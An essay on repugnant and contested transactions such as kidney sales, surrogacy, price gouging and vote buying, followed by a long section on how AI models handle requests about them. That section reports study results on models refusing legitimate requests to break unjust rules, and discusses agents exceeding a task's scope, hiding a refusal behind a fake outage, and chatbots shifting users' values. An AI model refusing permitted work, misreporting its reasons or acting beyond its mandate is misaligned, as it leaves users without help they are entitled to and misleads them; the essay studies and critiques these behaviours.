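The bioethicist Leon Kass argues in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a 1997 essay against human cloning, that repugnance can be informative even when nobody can explain it. He concedes that revulsion is not an argument, but holds that in some crucial cases it is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason can't fully put into words. Incest is one of his examples. Most people would still reject incest between consenting adults if they ran out of arguments against it.

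The usual reply is that people have felt the same certainty about things that were not wrong. In 1958, police in Virginia arrested Mildred and Richard Loving for being married, because she was black and he was white. A judge sentenced them to a year in prison but suspended the sentence on condition that they leave the state for 25 years. He said God had put the races on separate continents and did not intend them to mix. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967, when most Americans still disapproved of interracial marriage. No money changed hands, but the marriage meets Roth's definition of a repugnant transaction.

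The Lovings' case does not refute Kass, who never claimed that all repugnance is wise, but it does mean that he needs some way to tell wise repugnance from prejudice. His judgments will then rest mostly on the reasons he uses to do that. Repugnance also varies between similar countries. The Economist's reviewer points out that Americans may take money for their blood but could not volunteer for trials that deliberately exposed people to covid-19, while people in Britain could join such trials for a fee but get at most a biscuit for giving blood. At least one country's repugnance must be misplaced in each case, unless local conditions justify the difference.

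A feeling is evidence of wrongdoing only if people have it more often about wrong acts than about harmless ones. Repugnance at interest, life insurance and interracial marriage suggests that people often feel it about harmless acts, and centuries of calm acceptance of slavery suggest that they often fail to feel it about wrong ones. This list is biased against Kass, though, because people remember the taboos that later generations abandoned and take for granted the ones that still seem right, such as the taboo on selling children.

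A more recent defence holds that repugnance may serve a purpose even if the feeling is not wise. Avent (2026), in *What is repugnance and why does it matter?*, compares it to a wall in a house. Even if the owner can see no use for the wall, he should find out whether it holds anything up before he knocks it down. The Economist makes a similar point, drawing on the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that societies divide the world into the sacred and the ordinary. A society that treated everything as tradeable might lose some of the unspoken cooperation that markets depend on.

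Researchers can partly test whether repugnance signals hidden harm, because some places already allow transactions that others ban. For example, they can look for harm from paid surrogacy in the United States, where much of the country has long allowed it. They might miss slow changes, which is a reason for caution about large reforms. Repugnance is therefore a good reason to look for hidden harm, but weak evidence that it exists.

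### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for whether a transaction is contested or clearly harmful. None is reliable alone.

Informed consent means that everyone on whom the deal directly acts should agree to it, understand the main risks and be able to refuse without disaster. A strict standard would rule out many dangerous jobs that poor people take, while a loose one would allow someone to sell a kidney under pressure from a debt collector. A useful check is whether the same society lets the same person accept similar risks for similar pay in other work.

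**Harm to people who did not consent** includes injuries, financial losses and lost rights, but not distress at merely learning about the exchange. Sandel could object that this rule is biased against his view, because he thinks the spread of a bad attitude is itself the harm. A fairer rule would count a change in attitudes if there was evidence that people had begun to treat one another worse.

A transaction is contested only if people still disagree about it once they know how it works. Price surges meet this condition. In *Is the Price Right?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022) surveyed 7,612 Canadians and Americans about them. Respondents were more accepting when prompted to consider that higher prices can bring in more supply, but a large divide remained even when the survey made the gains explicit.

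The objection is that someone has to choose the facts, and a priest or a trade unionist would have chosen different ones from the economists who chose these. People can also agree and be wrong. If nearly everyone in a country condemns something, this test shows only that they are not divided, so a consensus should never be enough to classify a transaction as harmful.

When a transaction is contested, each side should be able to recognise the other's reason as a reason, even if they think something else outweighs it. A supporter of kidney sales can understand the fear of exploitation, and an opponent can understand why a patient on dialysis wants a kidney. By contrast, the Virginia judge's claim that God placed the races on separate continents gives people who do not share his theology no reason to object to interracial marriage.

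Religious people may object that this favours secular views. Many of them oppose kidney sales because they believe the body is sacred, and "human dignity" is no easier to prove. A reasonable response is to accept a religious reason if outsiders can grasp something close to it, just as people who don't think the body is sacred can understand an appeal to dignity. Reasons that outsiders recognise still need evidence, because people can justify prejudice with them too. Defenders of Virginia's law also said they were worried about the children of mixed marriages, which anyone would recognise as a reason if the marriages had harmed the children.

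### Six transactions

The table applies the tests to six exchanges in their usual form.

| Transaction | Informed consent | Harm to people who did not consent | Division survives the facts | Recognisable reasons on both sides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney sale | Depends on the seller's situation | Small, unless it displaces donation | Yes | Yes | Contested |
| Paid surrogacy | Often, though not from the child | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Contested |
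| Price gouging | Yes, but under pressure | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Contested |
| Vote selling | Yes | Serious | A little | A few | Harmful |
| Bribery | Often between the parties | Serious | Only at the margins | Only at the margins | Harmful |
| Contract killing | Not from the victim | Extreme | No | No | Harmful |

The four tests agree only on contract killing. Vote selling is the clearest case of an exchange that can satisfy everyone who takes part and still do harm. Satz asks readers to imagine a buyer and a seller who are fully informed, equally powerful and both better off in their own judgment. Their sale would still undermine the rule of one person, one vote.

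Vote buying can hurt even the people who sell their votes. In an invented example, a town has 10,000 residents, all of whom vote. A candidate for mayor plans to award himself a contract that will cost each resident $200, and he offers $20 for a vote. Each resident knows that one vote is very unlikely to decide the election, so taking the $20 looks like a gain. If 5,001 people accept, the candidate pays $100,020 and wins a contract worth $2 million. Although nobody lied and each sale made sense on its own, each seller ends up $180 worse off, and each person who refused to sell loses the full $200.

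The informed consent test misses this harm because it covers only one deal at a time, and Brennan and Jaworski's principle has the same weakness. When the first two tests conflict, serious harm to outsiders should usually decide the matter, because a buyer and a seller cannot waive other people's rights.

Bribery is harmful for a similar reason. An official who takes money for a building permit sells a decision that belongs to the public, and the people who live near an unsafe building never agreed to the deal. But the tests can have different results for the two parties, since an innocent driver who pays a police officer to avoid a false charge has hardly consented. People also disagree about payments to speed up a routine service the payer is entitled to. American law on foreign bribery exempts these payments, but British law does not.

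With kidney sales, the tests conflict in the opposite direction. Outsiders may lose little, and informed people remain divided, but a particular seller's consent may be poor. A broker who tells a labourer that his kidney will grow back is committing fraud, no matter how divided the public is about kidney sales. A regulated programme that pays well-informed donors and gives the organs to the patients who need them most is contested. Classifying them by name alone would put both in the same category.

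The case against surrogacy depends largely on whether it leaves children worse off, and Anderson's critics can ask for evidence that it does. The child's inability to consent doesn't settle the matter, because no child consents to the way it comes into the world. The surrogate's consent matters too, and it depends on the contract. She has much less control if the couple can make medical decisions for her during the pregnancy.

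Price gouging involves the most direct conflict between values and welfare. Elias and colleagues describe it as a clash between demands for a "just price" and the useful role of prices when goods are scarce. A high price can attract supply and lead people to buy only what they need. Suppose a shop has one generator left after a storm. One family needs it to keep insulin cold and can pay $600, while another wants to save a wine collection and can pay $1,500. If the shop charges $1,200, only the family with the wine can afford the generator, and the other family's insulin spoils. If it charges the usual $500, the generator goes to whoever arrives first. But the higher price may also persuade someone to truck in more generators from the next state, and then both families could get one.

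Which effect is larger depends on how quickly new supplies can arrive and how unequal the buyers are. In some economic models, a price cap raises total welfare when sellers are much richer than buyers and many buyers are poor, even though some goods then go to people who value them less. An economist can therefore favour a cap for its effect on welfare alone, and someone who cares mainly about fairness can oppose one if it leaves the shelves empty.

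People do not object to every high price in an emergency. *Anti-Price Gouging Hysteria Reflects Anti-Business Sentiment*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that some travelling nurses earned $5,000 to $10,000 a week or more during the covid-19 pandemic, and that the public treated them as heroes. Cato considers this inconsistent, but a better explanation is that patients did not have to outbid one another for a nurse. High pay attracted nurses to the places that needed them, while hospitals could still decide whom to treat first. A government could do something similar after a storm by buying generators at whatever price brings them in and giving them first to people who need them to run medical equipment.

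## How a model should handle requests about contested transactions

People ask models for help with surrogacy and emergency pricing while the arguments about both are still going on. Developers therefore have to decide how a model should respond when no answer will satisfy everyone. They have at least five possible alignment targets. A model could:

- follow the law where the user lives
- follow majority opinion there
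- present the main views and help with anything lawful
- adapt to the user's own values
- act on its own moral judgment

These targets mostly lead to the same answers about clearly harmful transactions, although a model that adapts to its user's values would need a separate rule against contract killing, because some users' values would permit it. They lead to different answers about contested transactions. The right answer also depends on whether the user wants the model to discuss a transaction, advise on it or carry out part of it.

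### Following the law

A model that follows local law gives a couple in Germany a different answer from a couple in California, which is presumably what the two legislatures wanted. Laws are public, and voters can change them. Following the law also protects the developer. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists avoiding legal and reputational harm to OpenAI among the company's goals (OpenAI, 2025).

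But a law can be unpopular, as the German and Spanish bans on surrogacy are, or unjust. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested what models do when a user wants to break a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. They had Gemini 3 Pro Preview write 1,290 informal requests for help, each involving one of 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs. In the control cases, the rule was just and the authority applied it properly. In the other cases, one of four things undermined the rule:

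- The authority had no right to impose it.
- Its content was indefensible, for example because it was arbitrary or obsolete.
- The authority applied it unfairly, for example retroactively.
- The user had a compelling reason for an exception, such as a conscientious objection.

In one case, a journalist under an authoritarian government wanted to get around censorship. Users always asked for help breaking a rule, never for help with a complaint or an appeal.

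AI judges rejected any case in which the user's method, such as forgery, gave a model a separate reason to refuse. They also rejected any in which a reasonable person could defend the rule. Two human reviewers later checked 200 of the final cases and approved 98 percent.

The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A response counted as help only if it gave the user steps to follow. Sympathy, general information and a suggestion to see a lawyer all counted as refusals. The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests to break bad rules and about 96 percent of the requests to break good ones.

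Some of these refusals may have had nothing to do with the rule, because more than half of the bad-rule cases required knowledge that other people could use to cause harm, such as how to get past a security system. But the models refused 59.6 percent of the requests that required no such knowledge.

The models often detected a problem with the rule. The AI judge found that they discussed its legitimacy in 57.5 percent of the bad-rule cases and in more than half of the refusals. Human reviewers found such discussion less often than the judge did, so the true figures are probably lower.

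More permissive models were no better at distinguishing good rules from bad ones. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of the requests to break bad rules, but also with a third of the requests to break good ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with only 8 to 11 percent of the requests to break bad rules. Extended reasoning made no real difference.

These results are evidence against making deference to the law the target, because a model that met this target would also refuse to help the journalist. The models also deferred to much more than the law, since many of the rules came from landlords, employers and housing associations.

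The results are less informative about contested transactions, because the screening removed every rule that a reasonable person could defend, such as a ban on surrogacy. If models refuse more often as a rule becomes easier to defend, they might refuse between 75 and 96 percent of requests to break such a ban, but nobody has measured this. Counting a referral to a lawyer as a refusal would also be harsh in these cases, since a good family lawyer may be the most useful thing a model can suggest to a couple considering surrogacy abroad.

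### Following the majority

Most Germans in Roth and Wang's survey wanted surrogacy to be legal, so a model that followed majority opinion would favor the couple, although German law does not. The case for following the majority is that the public has a better claim to settle moral questions than a software company, or than a professional or religious group that has influenced the law.

The main problem with this target is that it lets the majority decide matters that may be none of its business. Most Americans still disapproved of interracial marriage in 1967, so a model with this target would have discouraged couples like the Lovings. The target is also hard to meet. Polls cover few contested transactions, and people answer differently when asked whether something is ethical and whether it should be legal. A model that underestimates the differences between societies will also sometimes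 follow the wrong society's majority.

A single answer also leaves out everyone who disagrees with it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a model could do justice to people who disagree:

- **Overton pluralism:** The model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
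- **Steerable pluralism:** The model answers from whichever perspective the user specifies, such as that of a Catholic or a libertarian.
- **Distributional pluralism:** The model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If 62 percent of a country approves of paid surrogacy, the model approves in about 62 of every 100 conversations.

Distributional pluralism is useful to a researcher simulating a survey, but it would be a strange way to treat a couple who want advice, because chance would decide whether the model supported them. Sorensen and colleagues also found evidence that standard post-training can reduce this kind of pluralism.

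Overton pluralism fits the target of presenting the main views, but it doesn't show how many people hold each one. An opinion held by two percent of a country can appear beside one held by half the country, as if they were equally common. A model can avoid this by reporting poll results where they exist.

### Adapting to the user

Steerable pluralism describes a model that adapts to the user's own values. An observant Catholic who asks about infertility treatment may want to know what her church teaches about each option, while a secular user may not. Adapting to users respects their right to run their own lives and spares them objections they have already considered and rejected.

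The main problem with giving a model only the user's values is that this leaves out the other people in the transaction. A surrogate, or a labourer whose kidney a broker wants to buy, isn't part of the conversation. If the model has only the broker's values, nobody in the exchange will represent the labourer's interests.

The model also has to learn the user's values. If it guesses them from a name or nationality, it may apply a stereotype. Wedgwood and colleagues found that telling models a user's country brought their answers only slightly closer to opinion there. If the model guesses from the user's tone, it may tell people what they want to hear. A safer version of this target would use only the values the user has stated.

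### Acting on the model's judgment

*Blind Refusal* also provides the best argument for letting a model use its own moral judgment. To help the journalist and turn down the control requests, a model must be able to tell a bad rule from a good one. The other targets also require some judgment, since a model that presents the main views has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

A model's judgment reaches far more people than any one person's does. If a travel agent refuses to book a couple's trip to a surrogacy clinic, the couple can try another agent. A popular model would give the same refusal to millions of people, who had no say in it. Models also condemn some things more firmly than people do, so the refusals might reflect a view that few users share.

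OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives a related reason. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers models to follow a chain of command, consisting of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would object to the result.

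The post also argues that even a sufficiently intelligent model couldn't work out the right behaviour from a short goal such as "be helpful and safe". Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but in ethics, OpenAI argues, people can disagree without anyone having made an error, and intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make. This is especially true of contested transactions, on which well-informed people remain divided.

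The argument has a limit, though, because OpenAI still decides which rules users cannot override, and it concedes that what counts as helpful and safe depends on value judgments. It therefore settles fewer moral questions, but it still settles some. A published rule at least gives people something specific to object to, which they don't have when a model handles each case without one.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules and principles of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. He thinks the latest revision of the Model Spec has, if anything, widened the difference.

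### The Model Spec

Of the five targets, OpenAI's Model Spec comes closest to presenting the main views and helping with what is lawful. The current version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. It groups its guidance under five values: doing what people really want, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and showing care for everyone affected.

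Objectivity remains a strong default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they would like to hear. The model should therefore give the best case for legal kidney sales to a user who asks for it, but give a user who only sounds libertarian the same balanced answer as anyone else.

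According to the March post, hints in the conversation can change some defaults, such as those on tone, but defaults on truthfulness and objectivity change only when someone gives an explicit instruction, so that the change is visible.

The post illustrates moralizing with a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good response mentions the heavy regulation and strong competition, then sets out a plan. The bad response insists on dealing with ethical concerns first and begins with a list of questions about them. Even if its statements about tobacco are true, it makes the user justify a lawful business before getting any help.

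This example is easier than most contested transactions because selling tobacco is legal in almost every country, probably including the user's. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in October have answers too obvious to teach a model much about difficult cases.

The October 2025 version goes beyond a ban on lecturing by forbidding a model to adopt "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" as a goal of its own. Its examples include whistleblowing and vigilantism. A model that learned of a couple's surrogacy plans should therefore not report them to the authorities. Under the same version, a model should refuse a request only when the chain of command requires it.

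The new version also includes more on autonomy. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model may point out an overlooked consequence or suggest that the user reconsider, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. If a woman considering becoming a surrogate asks about the fee, for example, the model can mention the medical risks, but it shouldn't withhold the figure because it expects her to regret the pregnancy.

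Illicit conduct is harder to handle. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against facilitating or encouraging illicit behaviour, which Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. He finds that the current version's description of the rules nobody can override puts more emphasis on violations of "applicable laws" and less on physical harm, and he considers this a change for the worse. When a transaction crosses a border, a model first has to work out which laws apply.

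Newsroom America reports that the new version also includes a default on following relevant social norms, which could conflict with the advice against moralizing. Disapproval of a repugnant transaction is itself a social norm in many places. A model that gives that norm too much weight may raise the kind of objection that the tobacco example is meant to prevent.

OpenAI has admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The GPT-5.4 results in *Blind Refusal* may be an example. Breaking a landlord's unfair rule is often legal, so a ban on illicit behaviour can't explain every refusal in that study.

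### Influence without a recommendation

A balanced answer can still influence the person who reads it. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 American adults in September 2026. For each of three real dilemmas in turn, participants wrote advice for the people facing it and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

Only the second dilemma involved AI. Some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend a decision, and those instructions named no values.

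After the conversation, people in all three chatbot groups put more weight on personal values relative to social ones than the readers did. Personal values include independence and achievement, and social values include tradition and concern for others. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, mostly because the chatbot groups gave more importance to self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, the difference had almost disappeared. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their values had shifted.

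This is a modest reason for restraint. The effect was short-lived, the dilemmas were not about repugnant transactions, and answering a questionnaire about values is quite different from deciding to sell a kidney. The comparison group also read AI-written text, so the experiment measured the effect of having a conversation and can't show how either group would compare with people who used no AI. Participants used words and ideas from their own conversations in their advice, but the researchers did not detect that different participants' advice became more alike.

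There is better evidence that a model should not push its own verdict. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to change people's moral judgments shifted those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. A model that argued for its own view of surrogacy could similarly influence many users.

The September result is more worrying for a model that adapts to its user, because the values it detects halfway through a conversation may partly result from the conversation itself. A short-lived shift also matters more if the user acts before it fades. For example, someone who talks about surrogacy for ten minutes has no time to reconsider if their agent pays a non-refundable deposit at the end of the conversation.

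### From discussion to payment

Agents now browse, book and pay through their users' own accounts, so a model may respond to a request about a contested transaction by making a purchase. The October 2025 Spec requires the model and the user to agree on the scope of a task, including how much the model may spend and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants an agent to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking, the agent states the dates, the area for the hotel and a total budget of $4,000, and asks whether to go ahead.

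The October 2026 version changed the section on controlling side effects from a rule nobody can override to a default that users can explicitly change. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

Discussing a transaction, advising on it and executing it call for different standards. A model can discuss almost any transaction, including an illegal one, because people need to understand a ban to obey, criticise or vote on it. Refusing would also do the most harm to users who have nobody else to ask. Pattison and colleagues point out that people used to share advice about bad rules on public forums, where others could find it later. As people move to private conversations with models, a refusal may leave them with nowhere else to look.

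A model that advises one party to a transaction needs to consider how the plan would affect the others. It can do this without moralizing. For example, it can tell a couple that their surrogate should have her own lawyer, which will make the contract fairer and probably easier to enforce.

To carry out a transaction, a model needs clear authority from the user and must take extra care with anything hard to undo, but it doesn't need to approve of the purchase. If one agent refuses to make a lawful booking, the user can still make it himself. But if most people come to buy things through a few agents, and those agents all refuse the same purchase, their developers will have created something close to a ban without any legislature voting for it.

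### Three requests

Suppose a couple in Germany asks how to arrange a surrogacy in California, and a hardware store owner in California asks what to charge after a storm for generators he normally sells for $500. Or suppose an American visiting Berlin tells a purchasing agent to book him a visit to a licensed brothel, which is legal there. The table shows what a model would probably do under each target.

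| Target | Surrogacy abroad | Generator prices | Brothel booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow local law | Help, because German law does not punish the couple | Help set any price the state allows | Book it |
| Follow majority opinion | Help, because most Germans would legalise surrogacy | Advise against raising prices beyond higher costs | Book it if German opinion counts, refuse if American opinion does |
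| Present the main views and help with what is lawful | Explain the law and the main concerns, then help with the plan | Explain the law and how customers may react, then help set a lawful price | Book it without comment |
| Adapt to the user's values | Help, taking account of any doubts the couple have expressed | Favour profit or goodwill, as the owner prefers | Book it |
| Act on the model's judgment | Depends on its view of surrogacy | Depends on its view of markets | Depends on its view of prostitution |

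A model that follows the law would help the German couple only because German law punishes the doctors and agencies who arrange a surrogacy, not the couple or the surrogate. A model that knew only that surrogacy is illegal in Germany might refuse them by mistake. Majority opinion is no simpler to follow. A model that used Germans' slightly negative ethical rating of surrogacy, instead of their view on whether it should be legal, might help the couple but express some disapproval.

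If the model presents the main views and helps with what is lawful, it should spend most of its answer on what the couple asked. They need to know what surrogacy costs in California, who makes medical decisions during the pregnancy, and whether Germany will recognise them as the parents. They have almost certainly heard the moral objections already, so explaining those at length would repeat the mistake in the tobacco example. If they ask what critics say, the model should explain Anderson's argument as well as its defenders would.

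An Italian couple with the same question would be in a different position, because in 2024 Italy made it a crime for its citizens to use a surrogate abroad. The model could explain the law, the debate about it and lawful alternatives such as adoption, but it would not plan the trip. That refusal is defensible, though people who think the law unjust will call it blind refusal. The case would have failed the screening in Pattison and colleagues' study, because others can reasonably defend the law. The model would have no such defense for refusing to discuss the trip at all.

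For the store owner, the law matters most. After an emergency declaration, California generally limits price increases to 10 percent, which would let him charge $550, but it makes an exception for sellers whose costs have risen. If each new generator costs him $120 more, charging $620 would only recover the difference. Most people would probably accept this, just as most of those surveyed in 1986 accepted a grocer's higher price for lettuce when his costs had gone up.

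In a state without such a law, a model that followed only the law would help him charge $1,500. One that followed majority opinion would advise him to keep to his usual profit, even if a higher price would bring in generators from the next state. A better answer would explain both effects of a high price and warn him that customers often stay resentful long after the storm. The warning is useful business information, like the mention of regulation in the tobacco plan. The model could also suggest that he sell one generator per household, or set some aside for people with medical equipment. If he still wants to charge a high but lawful price, the model should help him set it.

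Acting on a request is riskier here than giving advice. Suppose the owner told an agent in spring to set his online prices for maximum profit. When the storm arrives in autumn and demand triples, the agent could raise the price to $1,500 while he slept, which would break California's limit and anger his customers. His instruction literally covered the increase, but he probably wasn't thinking of an emergency when he gave it, so the agent should ask him first. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec says GPT should check with the user when it expects that he might not endorse a request on reflection.

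The user in Berlin is an adult asking the agent to book a service that is lawful in Germany, not to discuss it or give advice. Most Americans in Roth and Wang's survey wanted prostitution to be illegal, but a clear majority in Germany thinks it should be legal. The agent should confirm the time, the price and the cancellation terms, as it would for a hotel. It should also watch for side effects he may not have considered, such as an entry in a calendar he shares with colleagues.

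The agent should stop if it finds signs that the woman is underage or working under threat, because the transaction would then be clearly harmful. General disapproval of prostitution is not evidence of either. If the agent won't make the booking for any reason, it should tell the user so openly. It should not pretend the website is down, because that would make the decision for him and hide it.

A travel company could also decide that its agent won't book brothels at all. The October 2025 Spec gives developers wide freedom to restrict what their products do, on the theory that developers who restrict users too much will lose them to competitors. This holds only if users have other agents to choose from.
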